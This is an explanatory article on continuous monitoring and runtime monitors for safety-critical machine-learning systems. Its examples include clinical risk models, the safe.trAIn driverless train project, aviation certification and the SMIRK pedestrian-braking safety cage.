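# Continuous monitoring in the operations phase of DevOps as a safety mechanism for machine-learning systems

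## What DevOps is and why machine learning needs monitoring after release

DevOps combines software development and operation in one repeating cycle of release, use and improvement. Continuous monitoring is the part of this cycle in which a team collects data on the running system, evaluates it and reports its findings to the developers. Teams that run websites monitor them mainly to keep them fast and available. Monitoring is also needed for safety when the software contains a machine-learning model, whose behaviour comes from training on data, and the model's errors can injure people. Such a model can pass every test before release and become unsafe later, even if nobody changes it.

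### The cycle and its last two stages

Many organisations used to keep developers and operators apart, and some still do. *A Survey of DevOps Concepts and Challenges* (Leite, Rocha and colleagues, 2019) describes how developers filed a ticket to request the release of a new version, which operators then installed by hand. Developers pushed for releases because they were responsible for new features, while operators, who were responsible for stability, tried to delay them. Updates waited a long time, and each side blamed the other when something broke. The agile movement had already got developers to work in short rounds with frequent customer review, but it offered little guidance on putting the result into use, a gap that DevOps filled. Leite and colleagues date the name to 2008, while the textbook chapter *ML Operations* credits it to Patrick Debois, a consultant who organised the first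 DevOpsDays conference in Ghent in 2009.

Diagrams of the DevOps cycle often show eight stages: plan, code, build, test, release, deploy, operate and monitor. The team first agrees what the software has to do, and developers write the code. An automated pipeline builds the code into an installable package and tests it. Release means approving the package and handing it over for use, and deployment means installing it on the machines that serve users. Operators then keep it running and deal with faults, while monitoring provides evidence for the next round of planning. The US Department of Defense's table *DevSecOps Activities and Tools* has separate operate and monitor phases, whereas NIST, the US standards institute, ends its cycle with operation and treats monitoring as an activity that runs through every phase.

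Operators of an ordinary web service, such as a site for booking hospital appointments, watch uptime (the share of time users can reach the site), latency (the wait for a reply), and the share of requests that end in an error. Cisco's *What are the Golden Signals?* lists latency, errors, traffic, and saturation, which is how close the machines are to full. It also gives an example of a contract under which customers are owed a refund if the average response time exceeds 150 milliseconds for more than 5 percent of requests.

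When a number crosses its limit, software alerts the engineer on duty, who checks whether the problem is real, limits the damage and looks for the cause. O'Reilly's *Monitoring distributed systems*, a chapter on practice at Google, advises sending such alerts only for clear failures, because people who receive too many start to skim or ignore them. If a new version caused the problem, operators roll back by reinstalling the previous one. Rollback works well for a website because the earlier version will usually still work as it did before.

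### How a model fails while its software works

MLOps extends this cycle to machine learning. A model depends on data as well as code, so a team has to keep versions of its data sets and trained models, and record which data produced which model. *Machine Learning Operations* (Chakraborty, Das and Gary, 2024) describes separate pipelines for preparing data, building the model and deploying it. DevOps already had continuous integration (merging and testing code at short intervals) and continuous delivery (always having a new version ready to release). MLOps adds continuous training, in which the pipeline retrains the model on newer data when needed. *The Pipeline for the Continuous Development of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Steidl, Felderer and Ramler, 2023) reviews 151 sources and lists alerts and schedules among the triggers that can start a new round. An alert can do so only if somebody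 is measuring a quantity that shows when a new round is needed, and the usual measures of a web service don't show this.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to alert ward nurses to patients who are deteriorating. Every hour, the model computes a risk score from each patient's pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate and laboratory results, and it alerts the nurse if the score is above a set threshold. It misses 40 percent of deteriorating patients who have chronic lung disease, a group that was scarce in its training data, and 10 percent of all others. While lung patients make up a tenth of those who deteriorate, the model misses 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 13 in every 100. Then a nearby chest clinic closes, the hospital takes over its patients, and lung patients come to make up half of those who deteriorate. The model now misses 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 25 in every 100, even though its code and its error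 rate within each group have not changed.

Every measure on the operators' screen stays normal when the model gives a low score to a patient who will be in intensive care by evening. The server is up and replies in a fraction of a second, and the request doesn't end in an error because a low score is a valid reply. *ML Operations* calls this silent failure. Rolling back to the previous model would not help much, because that model probably learned from similar patients.

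In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts in spring 2020 from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The share of patients with alerts each day more than doubled, from 9 percent three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases to 21 percent three weeks after. Daily alerts rose by 43 percent, from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of patients fell by 35 percent. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were right. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and more of them may have needed an alert. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them.

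Judging the alerts requires the ground truth, the correct answer for each case, which here is whether the patient deteriorated. On a ward, the answer can come days later, and the alert itself may make it harder to determine, since a patient whom a nurse treats in time may never deteriorate. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) reports outcomes for a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to predict hospital admission or death within 90 days for more than 5 million patients. Among patients whom the score placed in the top tenth for risk, the share who were admitted or died fell from 18.3 percent for the 2016 scores to 14.3 percent for the 2020 scores, which amounted to about 18,000 more false positives.

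Based on the published figures, the score classified 89.9 percent of patients correctly in both years. It always flags a tenth of patients, and in both years it caught about 48 percent of the bad outcomes. But those outcomes became rarer, falling from 3.8 to 3.0 percent of patients, which explains nearly all of the decline in the share of flagged patients who had one. A team that tracked only accuracy would have missed this decline, even though clinicians who acted on the flags were more often acting on the wrong patient.

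The ward model is a safety-critical system, meaning that its failure can kill or injure people or cause other serious harm. Engineers of such systems start by identifying hazards, the situations that can lead to harm. One hazard on the ward is that a patient deteriorates without triggering an alert, and the nurse has become used to waiting for one. Engineers also define an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions the system is designed for. Here it might be adults on general wards whose vital signs staff record at least every four hours. They then write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) cites UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, as a good example because it requires evidence and reasoning behind every safety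 claim. The ward model's safety case would include its 13 percent miss rate as evidence, but that figure was no longer accurate once the chest clinic closed.

### Three causes of failure after release

Gaps in the training data are present from the first day. Developers may have collected too little data from some part of the ODD, or may have covered rare and dangerous situations with simulations that differ from reality. Training also aims for a low average error, which a model can reach by doing well on common cases and badly on rare ones. The National Academies cite medical imaging systems that are trained on a university hospital's patients and then used at hospitals that serve veterans or rural areas. A model may even rely on a coincidence in its training data, as when one classifier distinguished bears from dogs by the snow in the background. In the ward example, the data had a gap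 of this sort for lung patients, which did limited damage while there were few of them.

Drift is a change over time in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* defines both kinds formally. Here $x$ is a patient's measurements, $y$ is the correct answer and $P_t$ is probability at time $t$. Data drift means that $P_t(x) \neq P_{t+t'}(x)$, so the mix of patients has changed. Concept drift means that $P_t(y \mid x) \neq P_{t+t'}(y \mid x)$, so the same measurements no longer predict the same answer. The closing of the chest clinic caused data drift. A new treatment that let patients with the same readings recover would cause concept drift, and the model would start to overstate their risk.

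The damage can be small in any one week and still add up. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a sepsis model built on data from intensive-care patients in 2008–2010 to those in 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, about 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than expected from its performance in the earlier period.

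People also change how they use a system. Nurses who get too many alerts may stop reading them. Managers may use a score meant for bedside warnings to decide who gets a bed, which nobody tested it for. Changed habits can also alter a model's inputs, and then drift is hard to distinguish from changed use. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) examined a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals. At one hospital the number of two kinds of blood test changed, presumably because staff ordered them differently, and the model got worse for several groups of patients. Its AUROC fell by 0.12 for those with respiratory disease. (AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who dies above a randomly chosen one who survives, so 0.5 is no better than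 chance and 1 is perfect.) Two other hospitals had switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, but the study found no resulting shift in the data.

The right repair depends on the cause. More data can fill a gap in the training data and retraining can correct for drift, but neither will get a nurse who has stopped reading alerts to read them again.

Not every change harms a model's performance, either. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* followed a model that supports decisions about blood cultures for a year from October 2021. The hospital kept changing its COVID-19 rules, and 328 of the cases were COVID-19 patients, though the training data had contained none. The model's AUROC averaged 0.78, in line with its earlier validations, and no measure went outside its control limits. Kolla and colleagues likewise found no significant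 decline in the veterans' score between 2016 and 2018. Neither the age of a model nor the size of an outside change is a reliable sign that the model has got worse, so someone has to measure its performance.

### Why testing before release cannot settle safety

More testing before release does not remove the need for monitoring, because test results hold only for patients from the same population as the test patients. Suppose the hospital tries the ward model on $n$ deteriorating patients and it misses none. If the true miss rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives a $p$ of about $3/n$, so a thousand patients without a miss rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a miss rate above roughly 0.3 percent. That would be an excellent result, but the closing of a nearby clinic is enough to change the patient population,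 and the 0.3 percent limit would then no longer be assured.

In an open world, the condition is bound to fail eventually. The National Academies use the term for settings where a system will meet new phenomena, such as a new type of vehicle or a new disease, even while it stays inside its ODD. Patients with COVID-19, for example, still fell within an ODD of adults on general wards. Developers can add a novelty detector, software that flags unfamiliar inputs, and test it on unusual cases held back from training. The value of this test depends on whether those cases resemble future ones, and the National Academies point out that nobody can check this before deployment. They conclude that systems in open worlds need an "outer loop", in which a team detects novelties in use, collects data on them and retrains the model. DevOps had already adopted much the same loop for speed and convenience.

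Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report mainly about generative AI. Tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings that leave out much of what happens in real use, and many AI systems can give different outputs for the same input. Although tests cannot show that next year's patients will be like this year's, they can show that a model is unfit for release, and the safety case needs their results.

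### Observing and intervening

Rao and colleagues define monitoring as any type of measurement of a system in use. The Google chapter defines it similarly, as collecting, processing and displaying data. Monitoring in this sense produces a chart or an alert, but the system does not change until a person acts. For the ward model, it could be a weekly chart of how many patients who went to intensive care had set off an alert beforehand. The chart can help protect later patients, but it comes too late for those it counts. Michigan paused its sepsis alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission.

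Monitoring can also include a runtime monitor, software that checks a system's inputs, internal state or outputs while it runs. The monitor can raise an alarm or trigger a fallback, a safer behaviour for when the model should not be relied on. The National Academies describe a detector for a car that may drive itself only on freeways, in daylight and in good weather. The system does not operate outside those conditions. On the ward, a runtime monitor could withhold the score for a patient unlike any in the training data and prompt the nurse to rely on the regular rounds instead.

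This kind of intervention comes in time to help the current patient, but the monitor's mistakes now affect that patient too. If it misses an unfamiliar case, the nurse gets a bad score without a warning. If it withholds scores too readily, nurses lose a model that would have helped them. The car's detector may also rely on a machine-learning model to recognise fog or rain, and that model will make errors too. A monitor that can intervene is therefore part of the safety-critical system, and the hazard analysis and safety case must cover it. This is one reason engineers of trains and aircraft have revised the last stages of the DevOps cycle.

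## How the operate and monitor stages are changed for safety-critical systems

DevOps depends on frequent releases. A web team that finds a fault on Monday can have a fix in use by Wednesday. Makers of trains and aircraft cannot release fixes this quickly, because an assessor or authority approves a particular design, and a safety-relevant change to that design needs a new assessment. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (Zeller, Waschulzik et al., 2023) reports that railway companies update safety-relevant software only every several months or years because reassessment takes so long. In the European Union, Regulation 402/2013 governs how companies assure the safety of such changes to the railway, according to a white paper on train maintenance by Europe's Rail (2025), the EU's rail research partnership.

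Long intervals between updates suit conventional software fairly well, because engineers specify what the program must do in each case and check that it does. But Zeller and colleagues expect a machine-learning model to need updates throughout the life of the train because of drift and gaps in the training data. Lawmakers may also require new test cases, which can force the developers to retrain the model.

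Suppose the hospital's developers retrain the ward model a week after the chest clinic closes. If reassessment takes a year, the old model will keep missing 25 of every 100 deteriorating patients until it is finished. If the hospital skips reassessment, nurses will get a model that nobody independent has checked and that may have become worse for some other group of patients. Siemens, the German Aerospace Center and a Spanish-German research group have each published a design intended to shorten this delay. The designs differ mainly in how much the running system may change by itself.

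### An assessment between development and operation

safe.trAIn was a German research project on a regional train with no staff on board. Nuremberg already has a driverless metro, but a metro runs in a narrow and controlled setting. On a regional line, trees can fall on the track and children can play on it, and the engineers assumed that only machine learning could recognise such obstacles well enough. Zeller (2025), in *safe.trAIn*, a keynote talk, gives the safety target: the system should be as good overall as a human driver. The project translated this into a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 1 percent, where

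$$\text{PFD} = \frac{FN}{TP + FN}.$$

Here $TP$ is the number of obstacles the system detects and $FN$ the number it misses.

In the design by Zeller and colleagues, a safety assessment comes between development and operation. Development begins with the ODD and a hazard analysis. Engineers then prepare the data, train the model and test it alone. Next, they combine it with the rest of the train's software and test the whole system in simulation, then on the train's own computers with physical sensors attached, and finally on real tracks. Each round of testing adds evidence to the safety case, which the engineers keep in a form they can extend whenever the model changes.

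The field test has two stages. In shadow mode, the new software or model runs on live inputs but controls nothing, and the engineers collect data on how it handles difficult conditions. If the results are good, they move to operative mode, in which the software or model controls the train's actuators, such as its brakes.

In shadow mode, the project can find out that the model overlooked a fallen tree or would have braked for the shadow of a bridge, but not what would have happened after the braking, because the real train kept going. This is the main reason for also having an operative stage. Shadow running also gives little evidence about missed obstacles, because regional trains rarely encounter obstacles. By the same calculation as for the ward model, showing with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 encounters without a miss. The project instead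 determines the miss rate offline, from scenarios with known ground truth. Long runs on empty track give better evidence about false alarms, because every obstacle the model reports there is a mistake.

An independent assessor reviews the safety case, and the train enters service if the assessment succeeds. In the operate stage, the train, unlike a website, must respond safely to situations that its developers did not consider, for instance by switching to a safe state. The monitor stage checks for unfamiliar inputs, drift and potentially unsafe behaviour, and collects data on them for the developers. The developers then prepare an improved model, which goes through the tests and the assessment before it reaches the train. Data from operation do not change the running model directly.

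How much time this saves depends largely on the assessor. Automation can produce a new model and its test results quickly, but Zeller and colleagues leave open how developers should deliver the necessary documents at the end of every short development cycle, and how much of an earlier assessment remains usable once the system has changed. If very little remains usable, developers will have new models ready every few weeks but still wait months to use them.

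### What safe.trAIn built

The automated pipeline was still a plan in 2023. Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues (2024) presented it in *Continuous Development and Safety Assurance Pipeline for ML-Based Systems*. According to Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, the pipeline uses Git, which records every version of a file, and automatically generates many of the test results that the safety case needs. Some results still need human judgement. For example, one tool draws three-dimensional histograms of the training data, and an expert has to decide whether they look acceptable.

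In Zeller's slides, the pipeline checks for changes, fetches the data sets, trains and evaluates the model, verifies it and publishes it as a package with a record of how it was made. Other scripts install the complete software in the virtual test field, trigger a scenario, run the tests and remove the installation. The pipeline also stores data points on which the model made bad predictions, for reuse. *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug (safe.trAln)* (Engel and Ortmeier, 2025) describes a related platform, SafAIre, which the company bridgefield built during the project. It runs a model on standard test data, simulates faults and issues digitally signed reports. bridgefield tested it with real data sets and with models such as the object detector YOLO v7.

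These tools cover the path from data to test report, but the project made less progress on the path back from operation. Zeller and Schnitzer examined 22 AI-specific safety concerns and found four relevant ones that the project could not show it had addressed. One is the gap between synthetic and real data. The other three are rare corner cases, model uncertainty and data drift, which each need a reliable monitor on the train in service. Suitable methods for drift exist in the literature, but the project did not apply them to its train. Zeller and Schnitzer write that the project did not address uncertainty, but Zeller's slides describe a partial implementation in the component that combines the outputs of several detectors.

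Zeller and Schnitzer exclude concept drift because they expect people on the track to look much the same throughout a train's life. That seems reasonable, since a new kind of vehicle on a level crossing would count as data drift.

The pipeline exists, but returning operating data to it remains a proposal, and the project did not run the full cycle on a train in service. DIN, the German standards institute, describes the driverless system as conceptually developed and validated in a virtual test field. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn*, an account by one of the research partners, mentions a "conceptual assessment" by the TÜV inspection companies, which is much less than an approval. Zeller and Schnitzer recommend shadow mode during normal operation as one way to test the model, but they do not report having tried it.

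A separate project, AutomatedTrain, has since put obstacle detection on a moving train. Global Railway Review's *Siemens Mobility proves fully automated GoA4 train operation* reports that a Siemens Mireo train prepared itself and travelled without a driver from the depot to its starting station, reacting to obstacles on the way. The project is limited to trips without passengers at no more than 40 km/h, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the German programme for digital railways, and does not yet have approval for regular service. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railway applications, says railways still need a safe MLOps environment like the one Zeller and colleagues proposed.

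### An operations phase for aviation

Aircraft engineers traditionally follow the V-model. They describe the system in increasing detail down the left side of the V, then test it against each level of description up the right side. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adapted this for machine learning in its W-shaped process, which runs in parallel to the V and adds steps for managing data, training the model and verifying the trained model. Engineers may return to earlier steps during training and implementation, but the process ends when the system has met its requirements.

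Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2025), in *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation*, compared the W-shaped process with the DevOps cycle stage by stage. The W-shaped process had counterparts for planning, coding, building and testing, but none for release, deployment, operation and monitoring. Their framework, developed at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), adds the four missing stages at the end and three steps at the beginning.

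The first new step is a concept of operations, a document in which everyone involved agrees on what the system is for. Engineers use it to derive the operational domain, the conditions for which the whole system is designed. Car engineers call this the ODD, but EASA uses that term only for the conditions covered by the machine-learning part, which may be wider. For example, developers of a landing aid might train its camera model on steeper approaches than the aircraft will fly, so that the steepest permitted approach is not at the edge of the training data. Each of the three descriptions has a matching test on the right side of the diagram.

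The monitor stage can check operating conditions against written limits of this kind. For an aircraft collision avoidance system, the operational domain would set ranges of values for the airspace, the weather and the other aircraft that may come near. A runtime monitor can compare actual conditions with these ranges and warn the crew when the aircraft approaches a limit.

The test results apply only if the system stays inside its domain, but the domain can contain cases unlike any in the training data, such as the ward's first COVID-19 patients, and the model can be wrong about them. Christensen and colleagues therefore claim too much when they argue that a system which operates only within such limits can be trusted to provide accurate guidance.

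Developers receive records of the real operating conditions and use them to build more realistic training data and to reconsider the requirements. If they change the concept of operations, they must check whether the operational domain and the operational design domain (ODD) still hold. Christensen and colleagues call monitoring one of the most crucial steps in their framework and think it may take the most effort, because aircraft makers seldom receive such data today.

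The harm a failure could do determines what the developers may then update. Aviation sorts systems into five development assurance levels, from A, where a failure normally means the loss of the aircraft, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Levels A to D all require certification before release. A model that recommends films on the seat-back screen is at level E, so the airline could update it over the air every week without certification. The collision avoidance system ACAS X is at level B, for which the accepted rate of hazardous failures is below $10^{-7}$ per flight hour, and every new version has to go through extensive certification.

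Installing new hardware requires grounding the aircraft, and an airline may prefer to wait for scheduled maintenance, so deployment can take weeks to years. The aircraft's top-level requirements also have to stay fixed, because separate teams develop subsystems that must fit together. The neural network should stay frozen during flight, meaning it does not learn.

Christensen and colleagues therefore suggest splitting the DevOps cycle in two. Developers run the faster cycle themselves, using a flight simulator instead of the aircraft, and submit a version of the system for certification when it is mature enough. The slower cycle covers certification, deployment and real flights.

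Close monitoring of frequent releases could not replace part of this certification, because flight experience accumulates too slowly to demonstrate the failure rate for level B. Demonstrating a rate below $10^{-7}$ per hour with 95 percent confidence from flight experience alone takes about $3/10^{-7}$, or 30 million, hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need ten years to accumulate those hours. If airlines released a new version every month, each would be replaced long before it had flown enough. The case for a new version therefore has to rest mostly on its design, its tests and its similarity to the previous one.

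The DLR framework is still a proposal. Christensen and colleagues illustrate it with examples but have not tried it on an aircraft in service. The company Daedalean had earlier applied the W-shaped process to visual landing guidance and traffic detection in two joint reports with EASA, but Christensen and colleagues point out that neither report covered changes to a model after certification.

### A fast loop and a slow loop

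*Developing and Operating Artificial Intelligence Models in Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (Martínez-Fernández, Franch and colleagues, 2020) proposes two parallel cycles, one inside the running system and one through its developers. The cycle inside the system is needed because a new model released next year can't help a vehicle that has just driven into fog.

The fast cycle follows a pattern called MAPE-K, for monitor, analyse, plan, execute and knowledge. IBM described it in the 2000s for computer systems that manage themselves. Take a driverless shuttle travelling at 50 km/h. Its software monitors the camera images and the distance at which it first detects objects. It analyses these readings and concludes that fog has cut the reliable detection distance from 60 metres to 25. Next it plans a response. With a reaction time of one second and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the shuttle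 needs

$$d = v + \frac{v^2}{10}$$

metres to stop, where $v$ is its speed in metres per second. At 50 km/h this comes to 33 metres, which is too far, and at 40 km/h to just under 24, which is enough. The software executes the plan by slowing down to 40. All four steps draw on shared knowledge, in this case the braking data and the detection distances measured in earlier tests.

Martínez-Fernández and colleagues propose monitoring the model's security, dependability, integrity and reliability, and combining these into a single trustworthiness score that can trigger an adaptation. The system also sends the relevant events and data to the developers. In the slow cycle, data scientists and software engineers use them to improve the models and deploy the new versions over the air. This can be slow even when no regulator is involved. Martínez-Fernández and colleagues cite an industry survey in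 which fewer than half of AI models were ever deployed, and those that were took more than three months.

Their design also makes approval harder because two vehicles of the same type may run different models, each suited to its own roads, weather and passengers. A city could have thousands of such variants, and an assessor who approved one would need an argument for why the result applies to the rest. The paper, presented as work in progress, offers no such argument and reports no implementation.

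| | safe.trAIn (Zeller and colleagues) | Extended W-shaped process (Christensen and colleagues) | Two cycles (Martínez-Fernández and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored quantities | Unfamiliar inputs, drift, potentially unsafe behaviour | Limits of the operational domain and ODD, real operating conditions | Security, dependability, integrity and reliability of the model, and its surroundings |
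| Who may act | The train may enter a safe state; developers change the model | Developers; the network stays frozen in flight | The system adapts itself; developers change the models |
| How fast | Safe state at once; new models faster than today's months or years, with no figure given | Weekly at level E; otherwise after certification, with deployment taking weeks to years | Adaptation while running; no figure for new models |
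| What needs new approval | Each new model, through an independent assessment of the safety case | Each new version at levels A to D | No rule given |

### Whether an adapting system keeps its approval

The last row of the table contains the main objection to the fast loop, which is that an approval covers only the system the assessor examined. If the loop adjusts the model's parameters in service, the test results in the safety case no longer describe the running model after the first adjustment. In a fleet where each vehicle learns from its own journeys, a thousand vehicles soon have a thousand different models. Christensen and colleagues recommend frozen networks because learning in operation makes both the design and its certification considerably more complex. In early 2025, a draft standard by the aviation bodies EUROCAE and SAE also avoided the problem by covering only offline applications.

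Supporters of the fast loop can reply that it does not have to learn anything, because it can choose among behaviours that the assessor has already examined. The shuttle could carry a table that gives a maximum speed for each detection distance, and the assessor would check every row before the shuttle enters service. When fog shortens the detection distance, the software would select a different row without changing the approved design. Martínez-Fernández and colleagues suggest something similar when they call for checking deployed models "against predefined capabilities and bounds", although they do not connect the check with approval. The safe state in safe.trAIn is the simplest example, with a single alternative behaviour.

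The reply is partly convincing, but it gives the assessor more work. The rule that selects the behaviour is safety-critical, like any monitor that can intervene. If the shuttle fails to detect the fog, it continues at 50 km/h with only 25 metres of reliable detection. If a pedestrian then appeared at that distance, the shuttle would hit them at about 33 km/h. The number of cases to assess also grows quickly, which gives designers good reason to limit the number of configurations. A vehicle with four speed limits, three models and two sensor settings has 24 possible configurations and 552 possible switches between them, and some switches may be dangerous even where both configurations are safe.

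The system also needs a safe fallback for every situation. A train can usually stop, although a tunnel is a bad place to do so. An aircraft on final approach cannot stop, so if a monitor withdraws the landing guidance 60 metres above the ground, the pilots must be ready to fly the rest of the approach themselves.

Confined adaptation can help with unforeseen situations only by making the system more cautious. For example, if a train's detector classifies a new type of signal box beside the line as an unknown obstacle, the train will stop in front of it each time until the developers have retrained the model and the assessor has approved the result. In the meantime, the operator may be tempted to raise the threshold that triggers the stop, but that change also affects safety and needs its own assessment.

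## Checking each input and output while the system runs

The shuttle in the last section slows down for fog only if its software detects the fog. A runtime monitor has to run this kind of check on every camera frame within a fraction of a second. It cannot compare the model's output with the correct answer, so it checks for signs that often accompany errors, such as an image unlike the training data or an impossible output.

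### One camera frame, step by step

Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 50 km/h in daylight when a man carrying a mattress on his head crosses the road 60 metres ahead. The training data contained many pedestrians but none carrying a mattress, and the model classifies him as a parked van.

The monitor first confirms that the sensor's frame is recent, has the right size and is neither black nor blurred. Then it compares the shuttle's position, the time of day and the weather with the limits of the ODD. The frame passes both checks, because the ODD sets no limits on what pedestrians may carry.

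The third check is an out-of-distribution score, which measures how much an input differs from the training data. The mattress pushes the score above its threshold. The fourth check is how uncertain the model is. It gives a van a probability of 60 percent and a pedestrian 35 percent, a narrow lead. The fifth check is whether the output is plausible. The radar shows the supposed parked van moving sideways at walking pace.

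The monitor then combines the results by a fixed rule, such as triggering the fallback when there are at least two warnings. Here there are three warnings, so the shuttle brakes to 20 km/h and keeps well clear of the object. The National Academies recommend this kind of caution. A car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and move closer, since a better view may allow it to identify the object.

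*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) lists four things a monitor can watch: the model's inputs, its environment, its internals and its outputs. In the example, the sensor check watches the inputs, the ODD check watches the environment and the plausibility check watches the outputs. The other two checks can use the internals, which are the values the network computes between input and output. Watching the internals can also reveal hardware faults, such as a disturbance that changes a value stored in a chip.

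An unfamiliar input and a wrong output are different things, though. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) uses the term "out-of-model-scope" for inputs on which a particular model is not accurate enough, whether or not they resemble the training data. A better model might have recognised the man under the mattress. The ward model missed many lung patients even though its training data included some. Out-of-distribution detection is therefore only a rough substitute for detecting errors.

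### Scoring unfamiliarity

One family of detectors uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and rebuild it. An encoder $E$ turns an image $x$ with $n$ pixel values into a much shorter list of numbers, and a decoder $D$ rebuilds the image from that list. The score is the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt pixels:

$$s_{\text{rec}}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2, \qquad \hat{x} = D(E(x)).$$

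An autoencoder that has trained on ordinary pedestrians rebuilds them well and will probably make a mess of the mattress.

Another family measures distance in the main model's feature space. A late layer of the model turns each image into a list of features $f(x)$. Engineers compute the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of these lists over the training images, and score a new image by its Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

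$$s_{\text{dist}}(x) = \sqrt{(f(x)-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu)}.$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions in which the training images vary a lot. For example, with two uncorrelated features whose standard deviations are 10 and 1, an image 5 units from the mean in only the first feature gets a score of 0.5, while an image 5 units from the mean in only the second gets a score of 5.

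Either score needs a threshold. Engineers usually set it by scoring familiar images held back from training and choosing what share to accept. To accept 95 percent of 1,000 such images, they sort the scores from low to high and put the threshold at the 950th. This method requires no novel images, but it doesn't measure how many of them the detector will catch.

Measuring how well a monitor detects novel inputs requires examples of such inputs, and the National Academies call collecting them paradoxical. Anyone who collects novel inputs will usually want to train the model on them, and then they are no longer novel. Engineers can still vary known properties, such as the height, colour or speed of other vehicles, and keep some of the resulting examples out of training for use in tests.

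*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports detector performance with two common measures, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC here measures how well the detector's scores rank novel inputs above familiar ones. FPR95 is the share of novel inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 percent of familiar ones.

### Measuring the model's own uncertainty

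A deep network can attach a probability of 99 percent to a wrong answer. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* that the probability a deep network attaches to its answer does not fully represent uncertainty, so it cannot guarantee a warning before a failure.

Engineers can instead train several networks for the same task and compare their answers. Suppose five networks give the man with the mattress probabilities of 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.6 of being a pedestrian. The average is 0.5, and the wide spread suggests that the training data contained too little information to classify him. If all five had given 0.5, the image would probably be ambiguous, as with a distant figure at dusk. The National Academies call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic and the second aleatoric, and more training data reduces only epistemic uncertainty.

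They also want uncertainty estimates to be calibrated. If a component assigns a 99 percent probability to a pedestrian heading for one of three places, the prediction should hold in 99 of 100 such cases. Engineers can adjust the probabilities with a fairly small dataset, provided it resembles what the system will meet in use. Calibration is therefore least dependable for unfamiliar inputs, even though these are the inputs that most need a warning.

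### SMIRK's safety cage

SMIRK is an open-source pedestrian emergency-braking system that Swedish companies and research institutes built for a driving simulator. Its components are now dated, but *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents the whole safety case in enough detail to work out the monitor's benefits and drawbacks.

The operational design domain is deliberately limited to a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar detects an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, the camera image goes to YOLOv5, an object detector. If YOLOv5 finds a pedestrian, a "safety cage" checks the result before the car brakes. An autoencoder reconstructs the part of the image that contains the detected pedestrian, and the cage rejects the detection if the reconstruction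 error exceeds 0.004. A rule engine then applies common-sense checks, such as whether the pedestrian is on the ground.

A rejection means that the car does not brake, because the engineers considered false braking the main hazard. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Borg, Bronson and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper on SMIRK, explains that a driver can still brake for a pedestrian whom the system misses, while sudden braking for nothing can cause a rear-end collision.

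The engineers first gave the autoencoder the entire camera image. This worked for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but the background hid any difference between a pedestrian and a simple shape such as a cube. Cropping the image to the detected object solved this except at close range, so the cage ignores objects nearer than 10 metres. Once the cage rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it whatever later frames contain, so one early mistake can prevent the car from ever braking for a pedestrian.

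The data came from simulating eight human figures in 616 scenarios each, with different speeds, angles and distances, and five geometric shapes in 20 scenarios each. The engineers trained SMIRK on three adults and a cylinder, and used two other adults, a sphere and a cone for internal tests. A separate team then verified the result on three new figures (a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker), a cube and a pyramid.

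Results for objects within 80 metres:

| | Images | False detections, YOLOv5 alone | False detections, with autoencoder | Missed pedestrians, YOLOv5 alone | Missed pedestrians, with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test | 105,588 | 444 | 13 | 173 | 193 |
| Verification | 158,066 | 330 | 23 | 210 | 2,972 |

SMIRK easily met its own requirement of at most one false detection per 1,000 images, but would have failed it without the autoencoder. The autoencoder rejected every geometric shape, and the remaining false detections were badly placed boxes around real pedestrians, for whom braking would have been right anyway.

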